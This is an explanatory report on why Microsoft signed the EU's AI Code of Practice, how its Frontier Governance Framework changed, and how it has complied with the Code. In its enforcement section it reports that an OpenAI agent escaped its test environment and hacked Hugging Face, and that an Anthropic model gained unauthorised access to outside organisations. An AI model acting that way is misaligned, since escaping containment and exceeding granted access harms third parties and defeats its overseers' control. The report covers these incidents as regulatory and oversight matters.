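| Microsoft | All three chapters | Trust in its models, support for European AI, its record of complying with EU law | The Act is complex and would benefit from simplification |
| Google | All three chapters | Access to secure, first-rate AI tools in Europe | Departures from copyright law, slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets |
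| xAI | Safety and Security only | Support for AI safety | Overreach on copyright, other requirements harmful to innovation |
| Meta | Nothing | None | Legal uncertainty, measures beyond the Act, harm to European companies |

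## How was Microsoft's signature read, and what has it done since?

Hardly anyone has analysed Microsoft's decision on its own. Press reports in the summer of 2025 mostly contrasted it with Meta's refusal, and analysts wrote about the large developers as a group. The explanations below therefore rest on general arguments and on what Microsoft has said and done.

### Why Microsoft may have signed

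The most charitable explanation is that Microsoft likes to cooperate with regulators. Its statements alone are weak evidence of this, since most companies would describe themselves as cooperative when they sign something. Smith spoke of finding a way to be supportive, and the company signed all three chapters in time for the first list. Before the Code existed, Microsoft and fifteen other developers had also made voluntary safety commitments, with government support, in May 2024.

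Signing was probably also the easier and safer way to comply. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, a researcher at the think tank The Future Society, argued that proving compliance by other means takes extensive effort. Microsoft had less to gain from that effort than most, since it already had a published safety framework that it could adapt. They also expected American judges to treat a refusal to follow the Code as a lack of reasonable care and punish it with higher damages, though they cite no case to support this.

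Their essay also describes a strategy they call "complain, then comply", in which companies first call a new rule unworkable and later follow it. Google once claimed it couldn't handle requests under the EU's right to erasure, and now routinely removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers have done much the same with emission limits. The essay appeared on 30 June 2025, a month before Microsoft's announcement, and is about the industry as a whole. Microsoft broadly fits the pattern, because it objected to the drafts and then signed.

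But the text changed in between, so Microsoft may have signed because the drafters had softened the Code. By July 2025 they had taken discrimination off the compulsory list and dropped the checks on third-party datasets. Nemitz and Oueslati complained that some in the EU had made signatures the "currency" of the Code's success, which let companies press for a weaker text by threatening not to sign. Microsoft benefited from that pressure whether or not it applied any. However, the concessions can't fully explain its decision, because Microsoft also accepted compulsory outside evaluation and the rules on manipulation, both of which it had opposed.

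Finally, Microsoft had a commercial interest in its customers' trust. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) presents the company's early publications under the Code as a way to give customers "clarity and confidence", and notes that buyers in regulated sectors want confidence in their AI suppliers. This would also help explain why Microsoft and Meta chose differently. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, while Microsoft sells software to banks, hospitals and governments, which may well ask whether a supplier has signed.

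The commercial and cost explanations are the most convincing, because both would have given Microsoft a reason to sign even if it disliked parts of the Code. No public document shows how its executives weighed them.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft published its main safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), in February 2025, before it signed the code. Under the framework, Microsoft first runs a "leading indicator assessment", which uses benchmarks for general skills, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, that it regards as precursors of dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the frontier on these, it gets a "deeper capability assessment". Testers then try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, and rate each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft promises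 to release a model only if every rating is low or medium once safeguards are in place, and to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026 keeps this procedure but changes some important terms.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
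| Models that get the first assessment | Models built for or expected to have frontier capabilities, and any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Models covered by frontier rules in laws such as the EU AI Act, and substantially fine-tuned models | Models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the model's risk profile | Updated Model Report, normally at least every six months for the most capable models |
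| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | At least every twelve months |

In the change log in Appendix II, Microsoft attributes the revision to the Code, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It doesn't specify which of the three led to each change, but some can be guessed from the details.

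Microsoft almost certainly added harmful manipulation because of the Code. Microsoft defines it as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", which closely follows the Code's wording, and California's law does not list mass manipulation among its catastrophic risks. Microsoft also follows the Code in defining loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But California's law also covers models that evade their developer's control, so Microsoft might have added this risk without the Code, though perhaps in other words.

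Other changes have little to do with the Code. Microsoft now promises to publish material revisions within 30 days, a California requirement that is not in the Code. The yearly review satisfies both California law and the Code. The Code explains much of what Microsoft added on risks, but Microsoft revised the document to satisfy several laws at once.

The revision also loosened some promises. Microsoft no longer commits to repeating the deeper assessment every six months, although it still repeats the first one that often. The new scope is wider in one respect, because the EU's threshold is a tenth of Microsoft's old one of 10^26 FLOP, which Microsoft had asked the Commission to adopt in June 2025. But the 2025 version also covered any model that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities, however little computing power its training took. The 2026 version relies on legal definitions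 instead, so a small but unusually capable model could now miss the first assessment unless a law covers it.

The 2026 framework has no risk levels for the two new risks. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to evaluate them and set criteria for acceptable risk. The Code requires both the evaluations and the criteria from signatories that have a model with systemic risk. If Microsoft has such a model, its public framework falls short on two of the four compulsory risks, though the version it gives the AI Office may contain more.

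Microsoft also keeps much discretion over outside evaluation. Its own experts, who are independent of the team developing the model, decide whether to involve third parties. Those third parties sometimes get access to the model and sometimes only review Microsoft's internal tests. This is closer to the voluntary system Microsoft had wanted than to the Code, which normally requires independent evaluation with access to the model. Microsoft says in its transparency report that over the past year it worked with ten firms with general testing expertise, and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in areas such as biological and cyber weapons. These totals don't show who tested which model or how much freedom they had.

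Microsoft says the 2026 changes provide greater transparency and do "not reflect shifts in operational policy". If that is accurate, the Code changed Microsoft's documentation more than its practices. That account is hard to reconcile with the less frequent deeper assessments, unless Microsoft had already stopped doing them every six months.

### When does fine-tuning trigger an assessment?

Under the 2026 framework, Microsoft also runs the first assessment on a model it modifies, whether its own or another company's, if fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the base model. If that figure is unknown for another company's model, Microsoft uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission's guidelines for GPAI providers use the same one-third test to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself, so the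 rule comes from the guidelines, not the Code.

Suppose a base model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Microsoft must assess its modified version once fine-tuning exceeds 10^25 FLOP if it knows that figure, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it doesn't. So for very large models, the rule is stricter when the developer keeps the training compute secret.

Microsoft's own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, shows how high these limits are in practice. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), it has one trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, reports that Microsoft pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

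6 × (35 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of this is 2.1 × 10^24, which is equivalent to fine-tuning the model on another 10 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens would take a thousandth of that. The rule will therefore apply to a company that practically retrains a model, but not to one that adapts it for a customer. Yet even a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Microsoft partly covers this gap by promising another deeper assessment after significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability, but only for models that have already had one.

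The same estimate puts MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training compute below the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Later training also counts, and would have to add about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to take the model over the threshold. Lockwood gives the number of processors in the largest reinforcement learning run, but that isn't enough to calculate the total, so it is unclear whether the Code's safety chapter applies to any model that Microsoft itself provides. If it doesn't, the gaps in the framework are not breaches, and Microsoft's signature on that chapter has so far been mostly a promise about future models.

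### Which models is Microsoft responsible for?

Many of the models that Microsoft sells belong to other companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* that Microsoft began offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through Foundry, its developer platform, on 2 September 2026. OpenAI rates the model a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI developed the model and markets it under its own name, so OpenAI is the provider and must assess the model's systemic risks. Microsoft does not become the provider just by reselling access to such models or building them into products like Copilot.

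Microsoft is the provider of the MAI and Phi model families, which it develops and releases under its own name. If it modifies another company's model heavily enough to pass the one-third test, the guidelines make it responsible for the modification.

Microsoft's signature therefore covers less of its AI business than customers might assume. The most capable models it offers in Europe fall under their developers' commitments, so a customer using one of them would have to check whether its developer has signed the Code. OpenAI, for example, has signed.

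### What Microsoft has published

The training data summaries are the easiest part of Microsoft's compliance to check, because they must be public. Microsoft writes in its transparency report that it was among the first to publish a data summary and a model card under the Code, for the image generator MAI-Image-1, which it launched in autumn 2025. This claim is plausible, since *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*, a March 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any summaries.

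The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80, of which 20 are Microsoft's. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none that the researchers could find. Only one of these, VITRA, is Microsoft's, while 14 are Google's.

Microsoft has published a good number of summaries, but their quality is mediocre. Its six graded MAI models all got a C+ for transparency and either a C or a D+ for usefulness. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's grades are similar or slightly lower. Several small European developers did much better, and one summary from Pleias got an A+ for both. In AIAL's *MAI-Image-2* (2026), a typical Microsoft summary scored 89% for transparency on private data sources but only 30% on public datasets, where the researchers found the information unclear and incomplete.

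Microsoft's older language model Phi-4 has the worst grades on the list, a D and an F. But Microsoft released the model in December 2024, so it had until August 2027, the later deadline for older models, to publish a summary, and it published this one well before then. The grades also measure how well a summary serves its readers, and the AI Office may use a different standard to judge legal compliance.

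AIAL has not yet graded MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft placed on the EU market on 12 August 2026, ten days after enforcement began. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), dated the same day, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text from sources including GitHub, Wikipedia, the web archive Common Crawl and Microsoft's own crawler, Bingbot. Microsoft also used conversations from consumer Copilot users who had not opted out. In the summary, Microsoft ticks the box for signatories of the Code and states that it respects robots.txt and paywalls.

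The summary is much vaguer about whose work Microsoft used, which is what matters most to rights holders. Under the heading for the most relevant domain names, Microsoft describes the kinds of site in the top 10%, such as news outlets, blogs and online shops, but doesn't name any. A newspaper can't tell from this whether Microsoft used its articles. Microsoft also keeps the sellers of its licensed data confidential. The summary gives July 2026 as the latest point of data collection, which looks wrong because Microsoft released the model on 2 June.

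The summary also undercuts Microsoft's advertising. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* contrasts the company's promise of "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data" with its technical paper, which describes training on pages from the open web. Willison pointed this out first. Training on unlicensed pages isn't necessarily illegal in the EU, where companies may mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. But the slogan would have misled a customer who took it literally, and the Act's mandatory summary helps correct that impression.

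Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, which covers the private preview, is less informative. Several fields, including the one for the public data summary, contain only the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information," although Microsoft is the provider. The blanks are careless but don't show a breach, because the card is not the documentation form that the Code requires, and Microsoft may keep that form private.

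Little public information shows whether Microsoft keeps its models from producing infringing output, which is another of the Code's copyright measures. The best available figure comes from a lawsuit in New York. In September 2026, Microsoft told the court that an expert had looked at 8.2 million Copilot conversations and found 24 passages matching the books at issue, Constantin reported. This is a litigant's evidence about an application and doesn't show how Microsoft's own models behave.

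### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on informal talks, and Mätzler describes its approach then as very cooperative. The formal requests of 24 August included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

Commissioner Virkkunen explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission sent no such request to others because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Separately, it asked about copyright at more than 30 companies that had either not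 published a training summary or not answered informal questions.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Microsoft had published most of its summaries, so it was a less obvious target for the copyright requests, but one missing summary or unanswered question might have prompted one. It could equally have been among the companies the Commission spared on security. Neither possibility has been confirmed.

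The first publicly known cases concern two other signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report from October that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Both have signed the whole Code, so signing evidently doesn't protect a company from formal questions after an incident.

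There is no public record of a formal request, an investigation or a fine directed at Microsoft. That is mildly reassuring, but enforcement is only a few months old, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. The AI Office might also have questioned Microsoft without announcing it.

### Did Microsoft get the simpler law it wanted?

When Linde announced the signature, she called for a simpler AI Act. A year later the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act. It mainly helped companies with high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, by giving them more time to comply. Microsoft may benefit where its products fall into that category.

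Microsoft gained very little as a provider of GPAI models. The duties on documentation, copyright and training summaries remained, as did the additional duties for models with systemic risk. Enforcement began in August 2026 as planned.

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. Nemitz and Oueslati had wanted the Commission to use that power if companies refused to sign, so that the Code would become the official measure of compliance for everyone. The change makes little difference to Microsoft, which had already signed. It matters more to Meta and xAI, which can keep complying by other means without the risk that the Commission will impose the Code on them.
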